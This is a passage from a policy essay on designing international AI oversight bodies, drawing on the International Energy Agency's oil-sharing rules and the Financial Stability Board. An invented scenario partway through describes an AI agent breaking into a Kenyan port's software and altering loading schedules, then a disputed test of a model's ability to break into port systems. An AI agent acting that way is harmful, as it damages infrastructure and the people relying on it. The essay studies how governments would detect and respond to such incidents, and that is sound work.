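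They also gave its staff a surprising amount of authority. Members had to keep oil reserves, initially enough to replace 60 days of imports. If the group lost 7 per cent of its supply, the staff would make a formal finding, and committees of officials would review it under 48-hour deadlines. Members would then have to cut consumption and share oil unless a special majority voted against it. One government therefore could not block action alone, as it could have under consensus.

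The founders of the International Energy Agency agreed on much more than governments do about AI. Nearly all were oil importers hurt by the same supply cut, most were American allies, and the strongest of them wanted the agency and led the negotiations. On AI, the strongest government is the one refusing such an agency. France still stayed out of the energy agency in 1974, fearing a confrontation with the Arab producers and American dominance, and joined only in 1992.

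The automatic rule also proved weaker than it looked. In 1979, after the revolution in Iran, members bid against each other for oil and prices more than doubled. Sweden asked to activate the sharing system, but its partners preferred to deal with the shortage informally. The agency later had more success when members agreed case by case to release oil from their reserves, as they did after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and Hurricane Katrina.

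The speed seems to have come mostly from the shock and the shared interest, and only slightly from the borrowed building. An AI incident that hurt many countries at once could have a similar effect. But if the AI agent that caused it came from one country's developer, the victims might form an agency against that country, much as the oil importers formed theirs against OPEC.

### Two ways to combine meetings and staff

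In the financial model, a technical staff works under a political forum. Ministers choose the priorities and make the commitments, while specialists write standards and follow up. The specialists have the attention of people who can change national law, but they are also exposed to the politicians' disputes, as the OSCE's monitors were when Russia refused to renew their mandate.

Governments could also create separate bodies for testing and alerts. The testing body would have few members, strict security and access to models. The alert body would be open to all and would need only contact lists, message formats and round-the-clock staff. A government could join one without the other, and a dispute over a test result would not interrupt alerts. The United States has already accepted an incident channel with China, so it might accept a broader one more readily than joint testing.

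The drawback of having two bodies is that some test results, like the attack on water plants, are also urgent warnings, so the secretive body has to share enough of the finding with the open one. In a single institution, one official could decide what to share. Two bodies would need a written rule, such as a duty to identify the affected product and pass on the repair within a day while keeping the method of attack secret. Small governments would also have to staff two sets of meetings.

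### One design through an incident and a disputed test

Suppose that Canada gets its board. In this invented version, about 25 governments, including the United States and China, are members and decide by consensus. National institutes run the tests. The board's staff of 30 in Geneva keeps the test questions secret and answers an alert line.

A port in Kenya finds that an AI agent has changed its loading schedules, and Kenyan officials call the staff in Geneva. Within an hour, the staff ask every member to have its developers search their records for traffic to the port. The design has worked well so far, and the request has gone out faster than if Kenya had called 25 governments itself.

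The inquiry stalls on Tuesday because an American developer finds a match, but its lawyers will not send records to an office whose employees include Chinese citizens. If members had agreed in advance on a minimum message, the developer could limit its report to when the agent entered, which flaw it used and whether it had stopped. That would be enough for Kenya to repair the flaw and for the staff to warn other ports on Wednesday. If no developer finds a match, perhaps because someone is running a copy of an open-weight model, the staff can only keep asking.

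Two weeks later the same developer wants to release a new model. Members have agreed that a model is dangerous if it can break into port software in more than half of its attempts. The British institute reports six successes in ten attempts, and the American institute reports two in ten. These results conflict less than they seem to, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six if the model's true ability were the same in both tests. A third test with 100 attempts would narrow the margin of error to about ten percentage points either way.

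The design stalls again at this point, and more seriously. The developer plans to release the model in five days and sees no reason to wait, and the American government backs its own institute. Because the board decides by consensus, the American government can block it from ordering a third test or declaring the model dangerous. China could do the same for a Chinese model.

The energy agency's voting rule would avoid this problem, because the staff's finding would stand unless a special majority rejected it within 48 hours. The developer could still release its model, since only the American government could stop it, but other countries would have a warning. The United States would probably reject such a rule, and China might too.

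A weaker rule has better prospects. The staff could send every member both results and an explanation of how the tests differed, without asking permission or giving a verdict. No government would lose an argument in public, and cautious ones could act on the British figure. Members would still have to agree, before any particular company was involved, that nobody could hold back an inconvenient result.

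### Decisions due next

The full General Assembly was due to take up the Russian draft resolution in December 2026. Adopting it would strengthen political support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue but would not give either of them testers or an alert line. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*, a month before the AI summit in Geneva. By May, the new Secretary-General will have had about four months to find out whether governments want to negotiate Guterres's framework.

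Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in 2027. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI near the top of the agenda and has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. Britain also chaired the G20 in 2009, when its leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. The United States, China and Canada will all take part again, so Britain's presidency may be the best opportunity for Carney's proposal. In 2009, however, the American president wanted a stronger institution.
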